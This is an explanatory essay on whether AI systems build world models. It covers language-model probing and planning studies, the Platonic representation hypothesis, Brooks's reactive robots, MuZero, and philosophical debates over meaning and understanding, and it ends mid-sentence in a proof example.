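Many of LeCun's opponents agree with him that a general intelligence needs a world model. But they think engineers don't have to build one separately, because training on text already produces one. Quanta Magazine names three researchers who took this to be obvious: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Ilya Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI; and Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of language models. If they are right, building a world model is not a separate stage on the road to general intelligence.

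### Why predicting text might require a model of the world

Sutskever gave the best-known version of the argument in March 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. In a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he described a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to reveal who the murderer is, and the task is to predict the next word, the murderer's name. Huang added that predicting it correctly takes a fair amount of reasoning.

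Hinton makes the same point about the complaint that chatbots are just "glorified autocomplete". He says that training a system to be really good at predicting the next word means "forcing it to understand", in a remark quoted in the blog post *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023). The post replies that much of what people do in research meetings is also glorified autocomplete. That is a fair warning, since people can often produce a plausible next sentence with very little thought.

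The example of the novel shows that understanding would help with prediction, but not that a network trained to predict will end up understanding. The network could also memorise answers or pick up shallow clues, such as that the murderer is rarely the first suspect. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the most efficient way to predict a lot of text is to represent whatever caused it. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that compressing the statistics of text requires understanding what it is about the world that creates them.

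Training should favor a world model when it is a more compact way to store the facts in the text. Suppose that a body of text mentions the distance between every pair of 1,000 cities. Storing the distances one by one takes 499,500 numbers. Storing each city's latitude and longitude takes 2,000, and the distances can be calculated from those. But if the text mentions only ten distances, between ten separate pairs of cities, the distances take ten numbers and the coordinates take 40, so training on that text would not favor learning where the cities are.

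Correctly predicting the murderer's name in a detective novel barely reduces a language model's total prediction error. With six equally likely suspects, a blind guess has an error of 2.6 bits, while a reader who is 95% sure of the right name has an error of 0.07 bits, so solving the mystery saves about 2.5 bits. If the novel has 100,000 tokens and the network averages 3 bits of error on each, that saving is less than one part in 100,000 of the total, too little to have much effect on training. The argument that prediction teaches a model to build a world model therefore works only if the abilities that solve the mystery also improve other predictions, for instance if keeping track of who was in the library helps with thousands of ordinary sentences. That seems likely, but it is a guess about what models learn in training, and Quanta Magazine reports the opposite conclusion, that today's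 models mostly learn "bags of heuristics", or disconnected rules of thumb.

### Looking for maps inside a model

OpenAI had an early hint from a small network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Sutskever recalls that one of its neurons came to track whether a review was positive or negative, although nobody had trained it to.

The standard tool for finding such information is the linear probe. A researcher runs words through the network and records the activations, the numbers that the network computes at some layer. The probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights chosen so that the result matches a known fact about each word. If the probe also works on words it wasn't fitted to, the activations contain that kind of fact in an easily readable form.

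Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world inside Meta's Llama-2 models. They fed the models the names of 39,585 places and fitted probes for latitude and longitude. In the largest model, the probes accounted for 91% of the variation in location among places not used to fit them. The figure was 86% for places in the United States and 36% for New York City, where many of the places were obscure schools and bridges. Probes for dates reached 84% for the deaths of historical figures and 75% for news headlines.

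However, the geography may come from the probe rather than the network. If the network only stores which country a place is in, the probe can learn one latitude and longitude per country and still score well. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. The average error, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5, rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but the wrong place. They call this weak evidence that the network has learned the layout, which seems about right.

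A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Researchers test that by changing the activations and observing the output. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in a smaller Llama-2 model that tracked release dates. When they gave the model the title and creator of a famous song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19", holding that neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted.

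This is good evidence that language models learn some geography and chronology from text and use at least some of it. But this knowledge is only a static map, and Gurnee and Tegmark themselves call such a map an ingredient of a causal world model, not the model itself.

### Planning a word ahead

A world model should also represent things that haven't happened yet. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that words rhyming with "grab it" were already active in the model at the break between the lines. When the researchers altered the representation of the planned word, both the rhyme and the words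 leading up to it changed. Anthropic says its researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

That last result matters because information about the future can be present without any planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, yet the model plans nothing. They therefore count a representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce that word later and to choose earlier words that allow it to follow. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes representations that a probe can detect from those that affect the output.

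Hanna and Ameisen tested Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "accountant", so the next word should be "an". The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Mid-sized models could answer a counting question and still write "there are 1 dog", so they could compute the number without making the verb before it agree.

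The researchers examined the model's computation with transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express part of it as features, each ideally representing one concept. Switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases it had got wrong. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because "a" is the default and needs no planning.

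The results for poetry were weaker. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines to complete, and the larger ones rhymed more than half the time. They often picked a rhyme early, but even the large models seldom chose the preceding words to lead up to it. So not every capable language model plans far ahead. Picking a rhyme such as "rabbit" early is also much less than the planning in LeCun's design, because it doesn't involve comparing several possible futures.

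### Keeping track of a changing state

Research on state tracking is closer to the formal definition of a world model because it examines what a model represents after an action. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes tests on short stories in which one character may or may not see what another does. Most models struggled, but two large Llama models and one Qwen model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly in both conditions. The researchers then replaced key words in a story with random ones, which removed the information the model needed. When they copied in the activations for those words from a run on a different version of the story, the model gave the answer that the hypothesised mechanism would produce, so its answers depended on those activations.

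Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found less favorable evidence. They used stories about seven boxes, in which somebody puts a watch into Box 1, removes a jar from Box 2, and so on, followed by a question about what one of the boxes contains. If the model updated a record of the boxes' contents after every sentence, a probe at the end should recover where everything is. For objects mentioned in the story, such probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes used only to detect whether an object was in the box the question was about were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

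The models, mainly the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, gathered the relevant sentences all at once when they reached the question, rather than keeping a running record of the boxes. That is a legitimate way to answer, but they handled removals crudely. The model attached a tag to the removed object that made its name less likely, whichever box the question was about. One would expect errors if someone took a jar out of Box 2 while another jar stayed in Box 5. Tang and colleagues predicted several kinds of failure from this mechanism and then confirmed them in the models' behaviour.

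Those who think language models build world models can respond to these experiments in two ways. First, a failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since the model might store it in a more complicated form. Second, the models had to answer immediately, and Tang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model can get around the limits on what it can track internally by writing out intermediate steps. A reasoning model that writes "Box 1 now holds a peach and a watch" has a running record, though in the text rather than in its activations.

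Good state tracking would also let a language model serve as a simulator for another agent. An agent that has to cancel an order on a shopping website can ask a language model to describe the page that each possible click would lead to, then pick the click with the best predicted result. Looking three clicks ahead, with three options at each step, takes 39 predictions and no real clicks. The agent could also train on thousands of practice runs with the language model simulating the website, as Sutton's Dyna learned from imaginary steps in a maze. In that role the language model is an explicit world model, because the agent queries it directly for predictions. The weakness that Tang and colleagues found would then harm the agent's training. If the simulation loses track of what the agent removed from the shopping basket, the agent learns from pages that the real website wouldn't show.

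### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If models learn about the world and not just about their training data, models trained on different data should come to represent things in similar ways. There is a little evidence of this within a single model. Anthropic reports signs that Claude has an abstract space of meanings shared across languages. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) go much further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that networks trained on different kinds of data, including text and images, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

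To compare a language model with a vision model, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the pictures that the vision model places nearest to it and the captions that the language model places nearest to its caption. The score is the share of pictures in the first list whose captions appear in the second, averaged over all the pictures. Better language models scored higher against vision models, as the hypothesis predicts, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two matches in lists of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 for a set of 1,024 pictures, so the overlap is real but small. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

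They offer three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some training methods make the similarity of two items a and b match

log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

up to a constant. If "rabbit" and "carrot" each turn up in 1% of scenes and together in 0.1%, they meet ten times as often as chance would suggest, and the similarity is log 10. If every event in the world produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, then the counts are the same in pictures and in text, and so are the learned similarities. Colours fit this quite well. Sutskever had pointed out that text-only networks know red is closer to orange than to blue, and Huh and colleagues found that colour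 similarities from text and from images both roughly match human perception.

The assumption is strong, since a caption like "a dog on grass" fits thousands of pictures. The formula also covers only associations, so two models could agree perfectly on them and both be wrong about what an action would change.

Later tests have narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, the researchers shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, then measure the similarity again. If the real score is 0.40 and 95% of the shuffled scores are below 0.30, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30)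 / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure that compares the whole arrangement of items, but stayed at about 0.85 on the overlap of nearest neighbours. As models improve, they agree more on which items are close together, but there is little sign that they agree on the distances or the overall layout.

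Global convergence remains an open question, because *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the way Gröger and colleagues correct for picking the best pair of layers can itself remove the trend. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that kept the trend and those that lost it differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that similar internal structures don't establish that the models represent a single underlying reality. The models might share the same spurious correlations. Huh and colleagues themselves suggest that the convergence may come partly from researchers, who share habits and hardware and often try to make systems that resemble people.

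### Where text stops

Huh and colleagues accept that two models can't converge if their data contain different information, and they ask whether language could ever convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. Ordinary objects raise the same problem. A sentence that says a glass is near the edge of a table is true whether the gap is one centimetre or five, so even a model that predicts text perfectly can't work out the distance from that sentence, and a robot reaching for the glass needs that distance. According to Kahn, LeCun argued more broadly at Davos that language models have succeeded "because language is easy" and that the lack of domestic robots shows what they are missing.

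Sutskever thinks a model can compensate for a lack of vision by reading more text. Visual information enters text slowly, so a person who hears about a billion words in a lifetime needs eyes, while a network that reads trillions of words can learn much of the same from text. This is persuasive for facts that people often write down, such as which colours look alike, but not for facts that nobody writes down, such as how far a particular glass is from the edge of a table.

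The usual remedy is to train the same kind of network on images, sound and video as well. Huh and colleagues found some support for this when more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models. The remedy addresses the complaint about text, but not LeCun's objection to next-token training on video.

### The laboratories that act on this view

Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind are betting that a world model will form by itself in a network trained on enough data of different kinds. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever as saying that in the first stage of training a network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". A second stage then teaches it how to behave. Neither stage is devoted to building a world model. Google DeepMind is hedging by also developing Genie as a separate simulator.

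Anthropic's leaders are at least as confident in language models. Kahn reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI models would do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years. That timeline leaves little time to develop a completely new architecture.

Sutskever was more guarded when he spoke to Patel. He expected next-token prediction to go "really, really far", but thought it quite likely that AGI would take a somewhat different form, probably one that combined next-token prediction with older ideas. He also said that OpenAI had been right to give up robotics because there was no way to collect enough data at the time.

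## The view that intelligence needs no inner model

LeCun and Sutskever disagree about how a machine should get a world model, but both think it needs one. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist then at MIT, rejected that assumption in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Earlier robots typically worked in stages. One program turned camera images into a description of the room, a second planned a route through that description, and a third carried out the plan. If somebody moved a chair in the meantime, the plan no longer matched the room. Brooks proposed leaving out the description and connecting the sensors to the motors as directly as possible.

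### Robots built in layers

Brooks called his design the subsumption architecture. A robot built this way has several simple control layers that all run at once, each with its own access to the sensors. Engineers first build a complete robot with only the lowest layer, which gives it one modest ability, and then add the next layer on top.

Allen, the first of these robots, had three layers and a ring of sonar sensors. The lowest layer stopped it from hitting things by treating every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance. The second layer picked a new random heading every ten seconds or so and added it to the pushes. The third looked for a distant open spot and replaced the random heading with one towards that spot.

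Suppose an upper layer pulls the robot forward with a strength of 0.5 and there is a wall straight ahead. At 2 metres the wall pushes back with a strength of 1/2² = 0.25, so the robot advances. At 1 metre the push has a strength of 1, so the robot retreats, and the two forces balance at about 1.4 metres. If a person steps in front of the wall, the next echo changes the push and the robot backs away without predicting where the person will go.

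Avoiding obstacles kept pushing Allen off the course set by its third layer. The lower layers didn't send the third layer a signal when this happened. Instead, the third layer measured how the wheels had turned and corrected the heading. Someone watching Allen cross a room, steer around people and reach the far corner might have assumed it was following a central plan. Brooks thought that plan existed only in the observer's mind.

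A later robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. According to the website A History of AI, its modules sent no internal messages to each other. When Herbert had driven up to a can, its arm began to move because the wheels had stopped turning, and its fingers closed when something interrupted a beam of light between them. The fingers worked the same way however the can got there, so a person could also hand Herbert a can.

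Brooks summed up his case by saying that the world is its own best model. The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it often enough. Allen therefore had an advantage over Sutton's Dyna agents, because it had no stored model that could go out of date. But this advantage depends on the robot being able to sense what matters before it acts. To find out what a careless push would do to a glass near the edge of a table, a robot without a model would have to push the glass.

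Brooks also argued from evolution that perceiving and moving are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. Life took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, and less than half a billion more to produce people who write. Language models became fluent well before robots could do housework, which supports his view that perceiving and moving are harder, but they learned to write without first learning to move. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) added that the design of computers had shaped how researchers thought about thinking, and that intelligence in animals works completely differently.

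### Agents that act without predicting

Brooks and his students designed their layers by hand. Today, a neural network usually learns which actions to take, by imitating human demonstrations or by model-free reinforcement learning. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues against Brooks's conclusion but grants that model-free agents able to handle many tasks have largely borne out his view.

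Some of the early successes came in video games. DeepMind's R2D2 learned 57 Atari games without a world model, using a separate copy of the network for each. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, reported that R2D2's median score was about 19 times that of human testers. R2D2 trained on 37.5 billion frames per game, equivalent to about 20 years of nonstop play at 60 frames a second.

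Helix, which controls the humanoid robots of the Californian company Figure, is closer to what Brooks had in mind. Figure's *Helix* describes a slow network that interprets images and instructions, and a fast reactive policy that issues movements 200 times a second. Unlike Brooks's layers, the slow network passes the fast one a representation of the goal. But Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that Helix folds towels without explicitly representing them as objects because such representations are brittle for things that change shape so easily, a criticism very close to Brooks's complaint about maps.

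In September 2026, Figure published results for Helix 2.5 in 30 homes its robots had not seen before. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial counted as a success only if they finished the whole task. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that they succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. More data can evidently improve a robot policy a great deal, though this one still failed nearly half the time.

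Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, also combines the two ways of learning. In November 2025, it introduced a method that improves its general robot policies through reinforcement learning on real tasks. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer policy that can use appliances in unfamiliar kitchens, including an espresso machine, and can fold laundry on a type of robot for which it had no folding data. The policy's prompts can include generated images of how the scene should look at the next subgoal. According to the Chinese technical notes *π₀.₇ (Pi-0.7) 训练范式与数据*, a separate world model with 14 billion parameters generates them, so π0.7 is not a clear example of doing without a world model. *WLA³* (2026) describes adding predictive world models to general robot policies as a parallel line of research, so researchers are starting to combine the two.

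A robot's training can also depend on a world model that the finished robot doesn't contain, as in Google DeepMind's plans for Genie. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company trained the robot's lowest control layer entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments, so the simulator had to supply the physics.

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks himself predicts that these robots will not become dexterous, despite the enormous sums investors are spending to train them. His main concern is the lack of touch data, not the lack of a world model. Helix 02 does have touch sensors in its fingertips. If policies like Helix succeed, they will support his 1991 argument but contradict his 2025 forecast.

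### Modelling only what matters for a decision

There is a middle position between a faithful model of the world and no model at all. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model only has to give the right answers to the questions that planning depends on. To evaluate a policy π, a planner repeatedly calculates

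T_π v(s) = average of [ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, v is the estimated value of the next state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The average runs over the policy's actions and the next states that the model predicts. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they give the same result in every state for every combination of policy and value function, even if they differ in other ways.

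Suppose a push leaves a glass at the left, middle or right of a tray with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If those places are worth 2, 4 and 6 points, the push is worth 4 points on average. A false model in which the glass always stops in the middle also gives 4, so a planner loses nothing by using it. If the goal then changes so that a glass at either end is worth 6 points and a glass in the middle is worth nothing, the push is worth 3 points on average, but the false model gives 0. Only the true probabilities give both 4 points for the first goal and 3 for the second.

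Grimm and colleagues proved a general version of this. As a model has to serve more policies and value functions, the set of acceptable models shrinks, until only the true one is left. A machine with a few fixed goals can therefore use a very crude model. No real agent has to serve every possible goal, and it will probably never need to model the pattern on the carpet, but the more general its intelligence is meant to be, the less its model can leave out.

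Training for value equivalence can save model capacity on narrow tasks. Grimm and colleagues collected data from random actions in small grid worlds, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task. They then trained some models of limited size for value equivalence and others, in the usual way, to make the observed transitions as likely as possible. The value-equivalent models led to better policies in nearly all comparisons, especially when the models had to be small.

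### MuZero

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, applies this idea on a large scale. One network turns the current observation, such as a Go board, into a hidden state. A second uses that hidden state and a possible move to predict the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third predicts the final outcome and the most promising next moves. Training corrects these predictions over five steps, using real rewards and outcomes and the results of MuZero's own searches. Training never requires the network to reconstruct the board, and the hidden state does not have to resemble one. To choose a move, MuZero searches a tree of these hidden states, simulating 800 paths per move in board games.

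Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero, which they designed, matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, although only AlphaZero had the rules to search with. On Atari, MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games with about half as many frames. When they trained a comparable network on Ms. Pac-Man with a model-free objective and no search, it learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. These results are good evidence that a learned model can help, even one that represents only what matters for the score.

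MuZero's model may be more useful in training than in play. After training, MuZero did well on Atari even when it took moves straight from its policy network without searching, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that planning helped mostly by producing better training data and targets, and that planning at test time added little in most of the environments studied. Training MuZero to also predict observations made its model slightly more accurate but did not change its behaviour in any important way, which is consistent with the value equivalence principle.

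The model is much less reliable away from familiar play. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on pole balancing, a simulated Moon landing and the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted total reward almost exactly over short stretches, but their errors were larger over longer stretches and for sequences of actions that the agent rarely chose. In the first two tasks, models from early in training gave very poor estimates of how well the same agents' later policies would perform. This limits how much an agent can improve by planning, because its model may underestimate a better policy.

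He and colleagues then removed the learned policy that normally guides the search, so that the search treated all actions alike. In pole balancing, the agents then did much worse with the learned model than with a perfect one. In the other two tasks, planning with the learned model failed completely. Normally, the search gives each untried action a bonus proportional to the probability the policy gives it, so an action at 50% starts with 50 times the bonus of one at 1%. This keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is most accurate.

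The three environments were simple and had no randomness, and He and colleagues warn against applying the result to other kinds of model-based agent. In Go, MuZero's search matched a search using the real rules, even with about 100 times the search time it had in training. However, the learned policy also guided that search. The two findings are consistent if MuZero's model is good for refining what the agent already does but poor for discovering something very different, and a general intelligence would need to do both.

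### Distant goals and hidden models

Reactive systems struggle when the right action depends on something out of sight. A robot that must turn left at a junction to fetch the salt and right to fetch a towel will fail on one of the errands if it always reacts to the same view in the same way. An instruction or a simple memory solves that problem. Goals are harder when they need several steps and some of those steps seem useless on their own, such as dragging a chair across a room to reach a high shelf. A policy can learn such a sequence through practice, but it has no learned reaction the first time it needs a new one.

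Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have encoded the transition function. The choices of an agent with purely immediate goals need not reveal anything about that function, even if the agent is perfect. *World Action Planner* (2026) adds practical evidence for world models. Its robot planner outperforms a version that carries out proposed actions directly, without imagining their results or searching for better ones, and the paper attributes the gains to the world model and the search.

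Brooks's approach can deal with some of this. Around 1990, Maja Matarić, working in his laboratory, built a robot called Toto that could reach places beyond the range of its sensors. As Toto followed the walls, it assigned a small behaviour to each landmark. When someone chose a destination, a signal spread from that landmark's behaviour through its neighbours, and Toto used it to decide which way to go. Toto had no central planner and no floor plan. But a network of landmarks that records where each turn leads is a small world model, so this solution is incompatible with the claim that the robot has no model at all.

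A second objection is that a system without a component called a model may still have an implicit one. Richens and colleagues cite growing evidence that model-free agents learn implicit world models, and some signs that they plan. Brooks can accept this. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his reply to critics who thought he had banned all representation from his robots. He said there could be "representations which are partial models of the world". But he rejected any explicit representation of the robot's goals, as well as the traditional kind of representation, in which a program keeps an objective record of every object.

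MuZero is harder to reconcile with Brooks's argument, because it chooses moves by searching through futures that exist only inside the program. An implicit model that covered nearly everything in an agent's environment would also be hard to reconcile with it, because such a model would no longer be partial. With his clarification, Brooks's case is strongest against the idea that engineers must build a world model as a separate component before they can build an intelligent machine, but much weaker against the idea that a generally intelligent machine will end up containing one.

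## The view that modelling a world is not understanding it

LeCun, Sutskever and Brooks disagree about whether a machine needs a world model and how it should get one. Other researchers, many of them philosophers, argue that a system could describe the world fluently, or simulate it accurately, without understanding it.

The tides show how a system can describe or simulate something without understanding it. A chatbot can describe the tides as caused by the Moon's gravity because thousands of books say so. A simulation that moves the Moon and the water forward step by step can predict next Tuesday's high tide, and also what the tide would be if the Moon were twice as far away. Someone who understands the tides can explain why most coasts have two high tides a day although the Moon passes overhead only once. The Moon pulls hardest on the water nearest to it and least on the water on the far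 side, which leaves a bulge on each side of the Earth. That person also knows, without running a simulation, that the tides would be much smaller if the Moon were much farther away.

### What understanding requires

Philosophers mostly agree that understanding concerns connections, not isolated facts. Stephen Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, argues that the objects of understanding are the actual causal relationships in the world, or more broadly what depends on what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains his later work in terms of maps with arrows between variables. A person who understands the tides can use such a map to anticipate that they would change if the Moon moved away but hardly change if the sea became saltier. Duncan Pritchard makes the related point that someone who has only heard from a reliable source that the Moon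 causes the tides knows the cause, but would naturally go on to ask how it works.

Applied to a machine, Grimm's account requires a causal model that the machine can use. A system that merely repeats what books say would not meet this requirement, but a good causal simulator would come close to meeting it. Some philosophers think even this account exaggerates the difference between understanding and ordinary knowledge. Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge already requires abilities, since you know that a traffic light is red only if you would have noticed it being green.

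Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, sets a stricter standard for understanding. He argues that scientists understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, and if the explanation fits the evidence and is consistent. He counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) applies this account to nine fields, including astrophysics. In one example, researchers simulated a black hole tearing a star apart. The simulation produced a bubble of gas hot enough to give off visible and ultraviolet light, which explained a puzzling signal. But the researchers also had to see how the assumptions they had put in led to the bubble, which isn't obvious from the output of a complicated model.

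A simulator does the exact calculations, so a successful run can't show that it passes de Regt's test. A machine could pass by predicting roughly what a simulation would show before running it. A machine that failed might still find a theory intelligible, because de Regt treats passing the test as sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) applies an earlier version of his criteria to AI-assisted science and, eventually, to artificial scientists.

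De Regt also distinguishes understanding from the feeling of understanding. People often think they know how a helicopter stays up or how pedals drive a bicycle when they are badly wrong. A chatbot's confident explanation, or the absence of any "aha!" feeling, would therefore be weak evidence about whether it understands.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller argue that a language model trained only on text can't even learn what words mean. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict one speaker's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place.

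The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply followed similar messages in the past. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, so it can't help.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which involves something outside language. Understanding then means recovering the intention from the words. They claim that no amount of text alone contains enough information to learn this relation. One of their examples is a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, but never on what any program does when it runs. It would be absurd to expect that model to produce the output of a new program.

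Bender and Koller also expected systems trained only on text to fail in practice. When they prompted GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with a message about a bear attack and some sticks, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots do much better, but that doesn't refute the argument, because leading models now also train on images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code. Bender and Koller accept that photographs, or tests that pair a program's inputs with its outputs, could let a system learn some meaning, so their argument no longer covers most of the systems that people argue about.

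The case against systems that do train only on text rests largely on the definition of understanding. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that this definition automatically rules out a system that handles only form. Bender and Koller's treatment of translation has the same problem. They say that if models trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, the lesson might be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If any success can be explained this way, success at a task can never be strong evidence of understanding.

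In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the definition. They note that "justice" refers to no object, and that people can think about a perpetual motion machine although none could exist. Even "postage stamp" doesn't get its meaning from actual stamps, because a stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house. It would be a stamp because somebody pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, a word's meaning comes mainly from its role among other concepts, and text contains a great deal of information about those roles. The ability to pick out the object is only one, optional part of a word's role. The octopus lacks that part for "coconut", much as people who had never heard of H₂O lacked a part of the meaning of "water".

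The answer therefore depends on what we count as meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that representations learned from text have no meaning if meaning is only reference, unless something supplies the reference indirectly. But they can have meaning if it also includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense. Frege's example was "the morning star" and "the evening star", which express two ways of thinking about Venus, a planet people once took for two different objects.

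A language model could learn how words relate to one another and still have nothing connecting them to the world. Similarly, the distances between a country's towns determine its map, but not which way the map is turned or whether it is mirrored. Locating three towns that don't lie in a line settles both. Piantadosi and Hill cite an experiment in which a few examples tied to the real world let language models line up their structure with the real one, which suggests that the missing connection can be small. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the octopus story is strongest if causal contact is the only way to represent the world. A match in structure, like that between a map and a country, might be another way.

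Another reply is that the text itself provides the causal contact. People can refer to Shakespeare without having met him because a chain of speakers leads back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the words in training text have such histories too, and that this may be enough for a language model's words to refer. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) concludes that the output of a program that copies long passages is meaningful in the way a photocopy is.

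The photocopier also shows why this reply is of limited use here. Its copy of *Hamlet* refers to Denmark, and nobody thinks that the machine understands the play. The causal chain may give the output meaning, but it tells us nothing about whether the system that produced the output understands anything. (The sceptical view of the output still has defenders as well, including *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025).)

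The octopus argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that a machine can learn to find a coconut from text alone, but it is weak evidence that the machine can't understand anything. It also doesn't apply to simulators, since a robot with cameras and an accurate world model can observe coconuts directly.

### Dominoes, proofs and Bohr's atom

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that such a robot might not understand either. They define a world model as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They use three cases from earlier writers to argue that understanding doesn't consist of having a world model, though they don't claim that AI can't understand.

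Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer built from spring-loaded dominoes, which pop back up after they fall. To find out whether 641 is prime, someone lines up 641 dominoes in an input stretch and tips the first one. Falling dominoes then carry signals through loops that test for divisors. A row called the divisor stretch falls if the machine finds a divisor, so it never falls for 641, which is prime.

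A model that tracks every domino can explain why a particular domino in the divisor stretch stays standing by saying that its neighbour never fell, and nor did the neighbour's neighbour. Gupta and Pruthi think that this misses the point, which is that 641 is prime. They are right that this is the better explanation. We can also use it to predict that the domino will stay up for 643, which is prime too, and that the corresponding part of an equivalent machine made of water pipes would behave the same way.

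But a perfect domino simulator could also answer most of these questions by running each case, though it would lack a single reason that covers them all. Sometimes the fact about primes is the wrong explanation. If somebody has glued the domino to the table, it will stay up for 642 too, and explaining why requires a model of the physical parts. De Regt and colleagues describe engineers who explain failures by combining a detailed account of the faulty part with an abstract account of the rest of the mechanism.

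The second case is about mathematics. Henri Poincaré observed that checking each step of a proof doesn't make most people feel they understand it. They also want to know why the steps come in that order, and until they know, the steps seem "engendered by caprice". Gupta and Pruthi's best example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. Many mathematicians can easily verify it but struggle to understand it.

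The proof looks at all the triples of positive whole numbers x, y and z for which

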